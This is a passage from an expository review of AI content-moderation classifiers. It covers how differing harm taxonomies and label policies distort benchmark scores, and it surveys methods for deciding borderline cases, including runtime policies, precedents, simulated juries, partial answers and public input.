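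Abdelnasser and colleagues chose the AILuminate taxonomy because the field "still lacks full consensus" on safety categories and many organisations keep their own definitions. They kept its 12 categories but shortened the definitions. AILuminate counts an answer that endorses a violent crime as a violation, while their version covers answers that enable, encourage or give instructions for one. Their definition of hate refers to expressing hatred, inciting violence or promoting discrimination, while AILuminate's refers to demeaning or dehumanising people. The software company Akka's *Hazard reference* also uses AILuminate as its main taxonomy, but it lists defamation under non-violent crimes instead of in a separate category, as AILuminate does.

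Da Cruz Filho and colleagues made larger changes, reducing AILuminate's 12 hazards to seven. They merged hazards that had too few examples or that a classifier could detect from similar features.

| Merged category | AILuminate hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate and defamation | Hate; defamation |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
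| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; also leaks of confidential company information |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice; also other harmful guidance |
| Illicit acts | Non-violent crimes |

They call the conversion back to AILuminate "lossy but consistent". It is consistent because it always expands the classifier's label "sexual content" into all three original hazards. It is lossy because the category alone doesn't show whether the user wanted a love scene or material about abusing a child.

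Merging sexual content with sexual crimes removes the flexibility that AILuminate gained by treating sexual content as contextual. An adult fiction service that switched off the merged category would also switch off detection of sexual crimes. It could raise the category's threshold instead, since the classifier returns a score and the taxonomy requires maximum severity for child sexual abuse material. But the service would then rely on scores to distinguish sexual content from sexual crimes, which AILuminate defines as separate categories.

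The written scope of the physical harm category is "operational instructions" for violence and weapons, so it also does not cover the extremist recruiting speech that AILuminate would treat as encouragement of terrorism. The classifier might still flag this speech, because Llama Guard 3 supplied its training labels and Meta's definition of violent crimes includes encouragement. It would then be applying Meta's definition instead of the one its developers published.

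## What differing taxonomies do to test scores

A classifier can apply its own definition perfectly and still do badly on a benchmark whose labels follow a different one. Every item that the two definitions classify differently counts as a mistake, so a published score reflects how closely the definitions agree as well as the classifier's skill.

Most studies report F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are right, with recall, the share of violations it catches. The formula is

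F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

Researchers often multiply the result by 100, so that a perfect classifier scores 100.

### Ten items under two policies

Suppose policy A forbids any reference to sex, while policy B forbids only pornography and erotic chat. The last column shows the verdicts of an error-prone classifier trained for policy B.

| Item | Policy A | Policy B | Careless classifier |
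|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for chicken breasts | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Bus timetable | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summary of a tax rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Instructions for using a condom | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Joke about a wedding night | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
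| Love scene that stops at the bedroom door | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pornographic story | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Erotic chat | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Pornographic script full of euphemisms | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |

A classifier that applies policy A perfectly has an F1 of 100 on A's labels. On B's labels, it has three correct flags, four false alarms and no misses, so its F1 falls to 60. A second classifier wrongly flags a chicken recipe and misses a pornographic script. It scores 40 on A's labels but 67 on B's, which is higher than the first classifier's score.

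A classifier that applies B flawlessly would also have an F1 score of 60 on A's labels, so F1 does not show which definition is wider, but precision and recall do. The classifier with the wider definition has perfect recall but raises false alarms, which lower its precision. The one with the narrower definition has perfect precision but misses four of every seven violations.

### Qwen3Guard's two modes

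The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) contains the clearest example of this effect on real benchmarks. Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on context or might be judged differently in different applications. These items count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so switching modes moves the boundary without changing the model. The table gives F1 scores on English prompts for the largest version (eight billion parameters).

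| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Average (calculated) | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode loses about 14 points on ToxicChat and gains about 15 on Aegis. The Qwen Team attributes this to the annotation criteria, which were more permissive for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation than for Aegis. Classifiers with a fixed boundary also change rank between datasets, probably for the same reason. WildGuard outscores ShieldGemma-9B on Aegis (89.4 to 70.3) but trails it on OpenAI Moderation (72.1 to 82.1).

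The headline average for this version of Qwen3Guard is 90.0, higher than either average in the table, because the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. The team discloses this beside its results, but it affects the ranking. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has a fixed boundary, averages 87.0, below 90.0 but above both strict and loose mode. A company that knows its own policy can sensibly choose a mode to suit it, but it should choose before seeing the test results, because choosing afterwards gives Qwen3Guard two attempts at each test when its rivals get only one.

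The team also compared versions of a smaller model trained with and without the "controversial" label. Without the label, the model averages 85.8 on the seven sets of prompts. With it, the model averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 when the better mode is used for each set, so the whole gain on prompts comes from switching modes.

Qwen3Guard's lead in classifying answers is more solid. Strict mode alone averages 83.6 on the English answers and loose mode 82.4, while the best rival averages 79.9. The two modes also differ less on answers than on requests, by at most 6.3 points. The Qwen Team suggests that some benchmark designers allow a doubtful request because they expect a safe answer, while others would block it. This difference no longer matters once there is an answer to examine.

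A missing category can distort an average even more than a misplaced boundary. One of the three Chinese sets of prompts is the Qwen Team's own collection on politically sensitive topics, a category that Llama Guard and several other classifiers lack. Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on it, while its rivals score between 5.7 and 48.3. Across all three sets, Qwen3Guard's average is 16.7 points higher than PolyGuard-Qwen-7B's. Without the political set, the lead shrinks to 4.9 points.

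### Where the "controversial" label comes from

People did not mark most of the controversial items. The original training data contained few of them, so the Qwen Team produced more in four steps:

1. It divided its training data, more than a million examples, into two halves.
2. On the first half it trained two models, using more safe examples for one and more unsafe examples for the other, so that one model became stricter.
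3. Both models labelled the second half, and any item on which they disagreed became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

A larger model later helped to correct errors in the labels.

The paper contradicts itself about the second step. It first reports that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but later describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples and the loose model as the one with extra unsafe examples. The team may have swapped the two descriptions. The procedure needs only one stricter and one looser model, so it works either way, but anyone repeating it would have to test which mix produces the stricter model.

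The "controversial" label also covers less than its name suggests. Both models learned from data that the Qwen Team had labelled under one policy, so when they disagree, the item lies close to that policy's boundary as the models learned it. Some of these items are probably borderline for people too, but others may be clear violations in unfamiliar slang. If the training data consistently marked condom instructions as unsafe, both models would flag them and they would not be labelled controversial, even though many other policies allow them.

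### One sentence, seven verdicts

Benchmarks contain different items as well as different labels, which limits comparisons between them. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, avoided this problem by giving seven systems the same 1.3 million English sentences. They built the sentences from templates that combined 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases, and added calls to action to many of the hateful ones. They supplied no definition of hate speech because they wanted to observe each system's own.

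Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service to 0.514 for Google's Perspective API. The scores show less about how much the services disagree than this gap suggests, because they have no common scale. Mistral's service flags a text above about 0.63, the researchers estimate, and OpenAI's above about 0.40. Perspective measures toxicity rather than hate, and it returns a score but no flag.

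The positive sentences are better evidence because the systems scored some of them at opposite ends of the scale. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. Either result could be right, because a policy that bans slurs covers these sentences, while one that bans expressions of hatred arguably does not.

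Nobody labelled the sentences individually, so the study measures disagreement, not error. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, the two researchers are now comparing the results with human perceptions. Developers have since replaced most of the models. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites other work in which language models also disagree markedly about the same content, and concludes that they do not share one stable notion of hate speech.

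### Tests with mismatched definitions

Researchers who compare commercial services on existing datasets have to decide which of a service's categories corresponds to the dataset's label. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five services on four datasets in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They found that definitions varied widely, some did not match the category's title, and some services published none. They therefore picked the categories closest to each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them.

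Amazon's service was the most accurate on two of the four datasets and OpenAI's on a third, and the two were nearly tied on the fourth. Amazon's service also looked strict on HateXplain and lenient on ToxiGen. It wrongly flagged 44.2% of the harmless posts in HateXplain but only 7.2% of those in ToxiGen, and it missed 20% of the hateful posts in HateXplain and 51.9% in ToxiGen. Differing definitions explain only part of this, because most of ToxiGen's hateful sentences avoid slurs and open insults, which makes them harder to detect under any definition.

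AUC helps to distinguish a badly set threshold from poor ranking. It is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 50% is no better than guessing. On ToxiGen, Perspective was only 61.6% accurate and missed three quarters of the hateful sentences, but its AUC was 82.9%. It ranked the sentences fairly well, and most of its misses came from a threshold too high for that dataset. A company could reduce those misses by lowering the threshold, whereas a poor ranking would require a better model.

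*Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. The researchers gave GPT-4o the dataset's definition of hate speech, which includes insults, obscene language and unconstitutional content, but the other two systems had to use their own. They also counted a comment as hate speech if OpenAI's service flagged it in any category, even self-harm. GPT-4o scored 59 without examples, OpenAI's service 49 and Perspective at most 46. The researchers acknowledge that the different definitions limit the comparison, although they assume that the definitions largely overlap.

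They then found that some of the dataset's labels were wrong under its own guidelines. Three annotators reviewed 313 comments that GPT-4o had labelled differently from the dataset. The annotators saw neither label, and they changed 201 of the dataset's labels. The new labels raised GPT-4o's score to 75, OpenAI's to 60 and Perspective's to 61, with no change to any system.

As the researchers acknowledge, the new labels favour GPT-4o because nobody reviewed the comments where it had agreed with a wrong label. The annotators were unanimous about 107 of the 201 changes but split two to one on the other 94, so nearly half of the changes may involve borderline cases rather than plain errors.

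### Scores across many policies

Researchers have also built tests that vary the policy on purpose. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a dataset unrelated to the classifier PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, uses more than 1,000 rules extracted from more than 150 policies in eight fields, including social media, finance and law. Language models then wrote texts that broke a rule and similar texts that complied with it.

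None of the 19 classifiers was best everywhere.

| Classifier | Social media posts and messages | Finance | EU AI Act | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76.8 | 85.9 | 50.8 | 83.9 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 5.3 | 83.5 |

Missing categories are unlikely to fully explain Llama Guard 4's score of 5.3 on the EU AI Act. Its default categories do not cover practices such as subliminal manipulation, but an older version, Llama Guard 2, scored 47.8 on the same texts.

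On social media texts, the 19 classifiers had an average precision of 70.1% and an average recall of 47.9%. Kang and colleagues call this a "conservative bias", because the classifiers miss violations more readily than they raise false alarms. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers define violations more narrowly than the benchmark does. A classifier that applies a narrower definition perfectly will also have high precision and low recall. The difference between categories fits this explanation. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 71.5 for hate speech, which most classifiers are built to detect, and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation.

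*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) kept the images fixed and changed only the policy. Annotators labelled about 120 images under five policies, from one that allows everything (L1) to one that forbids even a kiss (L5). The share labelled unsafe rose from 0% to 59%. The researchers then trained copies of a general model on one policy and tested them on all five, with the relevant policy text supplied each time. They scored L1 by accuracy because F1 is not useful when there are no violations to find.

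| Training | L1 (accuracy) | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary training on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary training on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model trained on L1 learned to call every image safe, which is correct under L1 but useless under the other policies. After training on L5, accuracy on L1 was about seven points lower than the untrained model's, and F1 on L2 was just over one point lower, so the table does not support the researchers' description of these losses as severe. The L5 scores are also less impressive than they look. Since 59% of the images are unsafe under that policy, a classifier that flagged every image would get an F1 of about 74, higher than the untrained model or the one trained by reinforcement learning.

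These models received the policy, so their wrong answers are failures to apply it. The cause is less clear for QwenGuard-7B, an existing image classifier in the same study, which scores 84.6 on a benchmark that shares its taxonomy and 43.6 on another called UnsafeBench. Its definitions may explain some of that fall, but the classifier had also lost much of its ability to follow instructions. When the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching, it produced a safety assessment of the street.

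### Separating a different definition from an error

To find out why a classifier scored badly, a developer can take a sample of its supposed mistakes and have new annotators label each item twice, once under the benchmark's definition and once under the classifier's. The annotators should not see the earlier verdicts.

| What the annotators find | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The classifier's verdict is right under its own definition and wrong under the benchmark's | Different definitions |
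| The verdict is wrong under both definitions | Classifier error |
| The verdict is right under the benchmark's own definition | Wrong label in the benchmark |
| The annotators split under a single definition | Borderline case |

The sample should include some items that were scored as correct. If a classifier built for policy A fails to flag the condom instructions, it has made an error, but the result is scored as correct when the test uses policy B's labels.

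This method requires a written definition for the classifier, and some companies do not publish one. Without it, a developer can still test for verdicts that would be wrong under any reasonable definition. Hartmann and colleagues replaced one group's name with another's in otherwise unchanged sentences. If a policy protects both groups equally, the change should not affect the verdict. They also found that Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. That result would be correct only under a policy that forbids almost any mention of Jewish people.

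If a classifier's definition is simply wider than the benchmark's, nearly all its mistakes will be false alarms, clustered in a few kinds of content, such as sex education. A classifier that applies its own definition badly is more likely to make mistakes in both directions, including on items that both policies plainly allow or plainly forbid. But a badly chosen threshold can also produce one-sided mistakes, so the developer still has to read some of the items.

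If a classifier accepts a written policy, the developer can run a more direct test by supplying the benchmark's definition and seeing which mistakes disappear. Those that remain are more likely to be real errors than differences in definition, although Piao and colleagues' results suggest that a model may keep applying the boundary it learned in training.

### What a leaderboard can show

A leaderboard shows how closely each classifier matches the labels of particular benchmarks. This is useful to a company if its policy and its users' content are similar to a benchmark's. A lead is more convincing if it holds at different thresholds and on several benchmarks with different definitions.

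An average over many benchmarks is harder to interpret than a score on one. A fixed boundary cannot suit both permissive and strict labels, so a classifier may rank first because its boundary lies between the two. An average can also rise without any improvement in the category a company cares about. Between the first Llama Guard and the fourth, the average F1 across 23 of Instagram's risk categories rose from 29.4 to 60.5, but on hate speech the fourth version scored 73.4, below the third version's 77.7.

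Public rankings do not show which classifier best fits a company's policy if the benchmarks use a different one. To find out, the company needs a few hundred items from its own product, labelled under its policy, with the borderline cases marked. It can use half of them to choose each classifier's mode and threshold, and the other half to compare the classifiers.

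## Ways of deciding borderline cases

An assistant must still respond to a request that has been marked as borderline. If annotators disagree about the history teacher's handout, the assistant can write it, refuse, or do something in between. Developers and researchers have tried letting each company choose its own boundary, following earlier decisions, keeping the conflicting verdicts, and adding responses between answering and refusing.

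### Supplying the policy at run time

A deployer (a company that builds a product on the model) can move the boundary by editing the written policy if it uses a classifier that reads the policy together with each item. Chakrabarti and colleagues developed one such classifier, CoPE, largely at the company Zentropi. It takes any policy and any text and returns a single digit indicating whether the text complies.

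A model could do fairly well at this task by ignoring the policy and flagging whatever looks like hate speech. To prevent this, the researchers trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another. For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. In some areas they also made small variants, for example by removing one protected group from a list. The same post could therefore violate one training policy but not another, so the model could find the right label only by using the policy.

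This training requires policies that give one clear answer for each item. Chakrabarti and colleagues set a minimum F1 of 0.9 for agreement between human readers, which means scoring one reader's labels as if the other's were correct. But the procedure they describe measures something else:

1. A researcher drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
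2. SafetyKit, a labelling tool built on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
3. People review the texts that received different labels, correct the labels and clarify the draft.
4. They repeat the cycle until F1 between the two versions is above 0.9.

The result shows how consistently one machine labels texts under two wordings. Human readers might still disagree about either wording. The reviewers set aside any text that the machine mislabels both times.

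Requiring clear answers also excludes many borderline cases from the start. The training policies contain no tests that depend on an author's intentions or whether a claim is true, and the researchers accept that highly subjective categories may never reach 0.9. CoPE's F1 score was 91 on hate speech (GPT-4o scored 87) and 89 on sexual content (GPT-4o scored 82), but only 73 on harassment. Most of the test sets were the researchers' own. On Ethos, a public hate speech dataset, the two models tied at 84. The seven areas did not include violent extremism.

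In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for the same purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which write out their reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
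| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| Larger version before the policy training | 32.5% |

These figures look low partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. If errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. On two datasets that need only one verdict per text, the larger version had F1 scores of 79.3 and 82.9.

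OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than a model that reads a policy for every item. Reading the policy each time is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own Safety Reasoner examines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for nuanced subjects where a developer has few labelled examples and cares more about explainable labels than speed. But the models' written reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy, so a deployer should check it before giving it to a user as the reason for a decision.

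A deployer who supplies the policy at run time can choose the boundary, but the policy's words are still open-textured. Suppose a deployer forbids malicious comparisons of people to animals "except in teaching". The classifier will return a verdict on the lesson plan for the school whose founders agree with the poster, and it may return the same one every time. The model would then be applying one reading of "teaching" consistently, which the deployer could easily mistake for proof that the word is clear. CoPE's rewording procedure is a partial check. If a rewording that should make no difference changes the verdict, the deployer has probably found a question that it needs to decide itself.

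### Following earlier decisions

A developer that has decided to allow the teacher's handout can use that decision as a precedent for similar requests. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested this approach with people and language models. Software retrieves the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one. The person or model then marks each as a precedent or not applicable, and the outcomes of the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

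The researchers recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments. They also recruited 60 crowd workers, from two groups with different experiences of online toxicity, to rate posts for toxicity. Some decisions relied on precedents, and others on written rules or guidelines. A decision or rating counted as accurate if it matched the one already on record for the group.

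| Decisions made by | Gain over written rules in four groups | Gain in the fifth group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points | 3.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Language models | 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points | 10.6 points, not statistically significant |

In four of the five groups, the gains for people depended on making the precedents binding. When participants read the same past cases but could decide freely, their verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. In the fifth group, a Reddit community where users ask strangers to judge their quarrels, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on written rules, but binding precedents brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of doubtful posts explains the difference, but they cannot confirm this from their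 data.

The test favored the method because the precedents and the correct answers came from the same record. If a community's moderators had wrongly removed a certain kind of joke for years, binding precedents would reproduce the error, and each repetition would count as accurate. High accuracy is therefore reassuring only if the developer trusts its past decisions.

A new assistant has no such record. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues propose a way to build one, using legal advice as their example. They collected 33 questions, many from an online forum, and asked 20 legal experts which facts would change their view of a suitable answer. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, these facts included whether children played the games and where the company operated. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the questions that changed such details. In the last step,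 members of the public rate five kinds of response to each case, including a policy warning, a specific answer and a follow-up question.

For the handout, a developer could vary the pupils' ages, the school and the amount of critical commentary. This would show which facts matter, but adding details helps only if the doubt comes from missing facts. Feng and colleagues did not test whether a case repository improves an assistant's answers, and they warn that ambiguous cases may make poor precedents.

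According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this approach is appealing because people can agree about a particular case even when they cannot agree on a principle. The paper traces the idea to common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on reasoning by analogy. Two annotators might both allow the handout, one because it teaches history and the other because she dislikes censorship. But they may disagree about the next request, for a poster with the same comparison and no commentary, because they never agreed on a reason for allowing the handout.

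Precedents can also conflict. Suppose a developer has allowed a museum caption that quotes the rat comparison and prohibited a T-shirt that quotes it. The handout has a similar purpose to the caption, but it is made for distribution, like the T-shirt. Somebody has to decide which resemblance matters, which again raises Hart's question about "relevant" respects. Chen and Zhang's system combines the chosen precedents and has a rule for breaking ties. A developer could instead give a specialist team's rulings priority over frontline labels, much as a higher court's decisions bind a lower court.

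An unforeseen case may have no close precedent, but the software will still retrieve the 15 nearest cases, however distant they are. A developer therefore needs to set a minimum level of similarity. If no precedent meets it, a person decides the case, and the decision becomes a new precedent.

Precedents can also go out of date. Chen and Zhang note that a community's norms change as its membership changes, but they shuffled their cases before choosing the precedents, so their experiment cannot show how quickly old decisions become misleading. For example, Meta revised its policy in January 2025, so a 2024 decision to remove "Trans people don't exist" would now support the wrong verdict. If the developer records the date and clause behind every precedent, it can retire those that depend on deleted wording. Outdated precedents are harder to notice when the policy has stayed the same but circumstances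 have changed, for instance when an extremist group adopts a harmless phrase as its slogan.

### Keeping several verdicts

A classifier can predict how annotators would divide on an item, for example that 40% would call it toxic. But Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that the percentage does not show who disagrees. A remark about a small minority may offend few annotators simply because few of them belong to it.

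Jury learning trains a model to predict each annotator's rating from that person's other ratings and background. The deployer then chooses the composition of a 12-member jury, for example by gender, race and political affiliation. The software assembles 100 such juries from the simulated annotators, predicts how each would rate the item, and uses the median result. The model's average error in predicting an individual annotator's rating was 0.61 points on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier.

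Eighteen online moderators designed juries, and the researchers could analyse 16 of them. The share of non-White members in the juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's annotators. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. These changes were more common among disputed comments. Any two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest. However, the prediction method changed along with the people represented, so some verdicts may have changed because the new system was more accurate rather than because the moderators chose different jurors.

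An obvious objection is that an assistant must do one thing, however many verdicts it keeps. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and their median jury produces a single decision. The spread of verdicts is still useful, because a deployer can require different levels of agreement for different actions. If it wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes, it should act when the probability of a violation exceeds

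cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

A company that considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed violation would need a 90% probability of a violation before suspending an account. If it considers a needless warning a quarter as bad as a missed violation, it would need only a 20% probability to show a warning.

This calculation suits doubts about facts better than moral disagreements. If 40% of annotators find a joke demeaning, there is not necessarily a 40% chance that it is. The threshold then determines how many objectors are enough to treat the joke as demeaning, and the deployer cannot settle that number by calculating how harmful each kind of error would be.

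The jury system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. This is more informative than a percentage alone because it shows which viewpoint the verdict depends on. If replacing one juror would reverse the verdict, the deployer may want a person to look at the item.

Simulated jurors do not discuss a case, and they are modelled on people who rated toxicity, which may differ from what a deployer's clause forbids. A deployer can pick jurors who will give the verdict it wants. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing each jury's composition and warn against an "abdication of responsibility", in which a platform blames the jury for a decision that the platform should itself defend.

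### Responses between yes and no

Large platforms often use severity or confidence scores to choose between automatic action and human review. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label can serve a similar purpose by separating doubtful items from clear ones. A scale of mild, serious and severe violations has more boundaries than a simple ban, so annotators have more to disagree about. But mistaking one level for the next does less harm if the two have similar consequences.

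Human review makes most sense where software is least reliable. Alipour and colleagues found that language models matched the final decisions of Reddit's moderators less well in disputed cases than undisputed ones. They treated the last recorded action as correct, so the result shows how hard the moderators' decisions are to predict, not how good they are. Moderators also left few explanations for later reviewers to learn from. Only about 16% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs had an interpretable reason attached to any decision.

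An appeal can supply a missing fact. For instance, the Instagram user who posted the reclaimed Arabic words could explain the account's purpose. But appeals mostly correct wrongful blocking, because the person who wanted the content is the one who complains. If an assistant wrongly writes a hateful joke in a private conversation, the people it insults may never see it and so cannot object.

An assistant can also give a partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes how an earlier model, o3, responded to two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI had trained it to judge the user's apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

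The researchers instead trained models to judge their own answers. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Further training rewards each answer with

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 earns 0.45, while a completely safe general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

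OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and tested it on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The company reports that in a controlled comparison, safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on harmless and malicious ones. It also reports that the models became more helpful. More than half of the prompts concerned illicit conduct, so the evidence is thinner for hate speech and erotica, which the test also included.

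The method decides borderline cases by judging the answer instead of the request. Under OpenAI's revised policy on illicit conduct, the test is whether an answer "would materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A broad overview of common car theft methods is acceptable, but someone still has to decide how much detail would help a thief. Training allowed intermediate safety scores for minor violations, but graders in the evaluation had to label every doubtful answer safe or unsafe.

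Partial answers work best when the dangerous detail can be separated from the useful explanation. They work less well when the user wants the disputed feature itself, as with a joke whose whole point is an offensive stereotype. Other researchers have kept refusals but made them more useful. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, and steers the refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

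### Who should set a disputed boundary?

With any of these methods, someone has to write the policy, rule on the first cases, choose the jury or define a safe answer. OpenAI has asked the public for help with its own rules. In February 2025, it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. It found that participants largely agreed with the document, and it changed some of the text where they did not.

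OpenAI kept the final decision. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the company turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The participants were therefore advisers, even though OpenAI wrote in its announcement that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. One argument for this arrangement is that the company remains answerable for its product and could use a binding public vote to avoid blame, as Gordon and colleagues fear could happen with juries.

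General agreement with the Model Spec is also weak evidence about borderline cases. Most people could accept nearly all of a long document and still split evenly over erotica or ethnic jokes. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure such a split to within about three percentage points. But if the sample had 20 people from each of 50 countries, the margin of error within each country would be about 22 points.

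Even a perfect survey would not show whose opinion should count most. If 70% of the public find a joke harmless and 70% of the group it mocks find it degrading, a general survey would support allowing it, while a jury drawn mainly from that group would reject it. The developer has to choose between these procedures before it can use either result. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continued investment in public feedback, which could better inform such choices.

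### Cases A, B and C under each method

The three invented requests show how much a method's usefulness depends on the kind of doubt.

| Method | Case A: recruiting speech for an invented movement | Case B: jokes about the user's own ethnic group | Case C: fairly explicit love scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy supplied at run time | A fiction service can allow speeches for invented movements, but must decide how closely one may resemble a real group | A comedy service can allow mild stereotypes for every user, without checking ethnicity | A publisher can list the acts that a scene may describe |
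| Precedent | Past rulings help if they record why a speech was or was not reusable by real recruiters | A ruling that allows the wedding joke is little help with the rat joke | Several decided scenes can mark points on a scale of explicitness |
| Several verdicts | Jurors may divide over the movement's cause, which does not show how dangerous the speech is | The result may depend on how many jurors belong to the group | The deployer can set a cut-off for the share of readers who find the scene too explicit |
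| Partial answer | The assistant writes the speech as part of a scene, with details that make reuse harder | It writes the wedding joke and leaves out the rat joke | It writes a less explicit scene and tells the user so |
| Human review | A specialist can compare the speech with real propaganda | A reviewer can ask about the audience but may be unable to confirm the user's ethnicity | A reviewer can read the surrounding chapter if the writer supplies it |

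Case C is the easiest to manage because its main difficulty is a matter of degree. If the developer knows that the user is an adult, it can set a usable boundary with any of a list of acts, a set of decided scenes or a cut-off.

For Case B, allowing mild stereotypes for everyone avoids the question of whether the user belongs to the group, but also lets outsiders request the same jokes. Even with a precedent or a jury, a deployer that wants to reserve those jokes for members would have to accept the user's word or collect sensitive personal information.

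In Case A, gathering more opinions about the leader's cause would not show whether a recruiter could use the speech. Writing the speech into a scene reduces the danger. But if the novelist needs an uninterrupted speech that would work equally well outside the book, the deployer must again choose between weakening the novel and putting its readers at risk.
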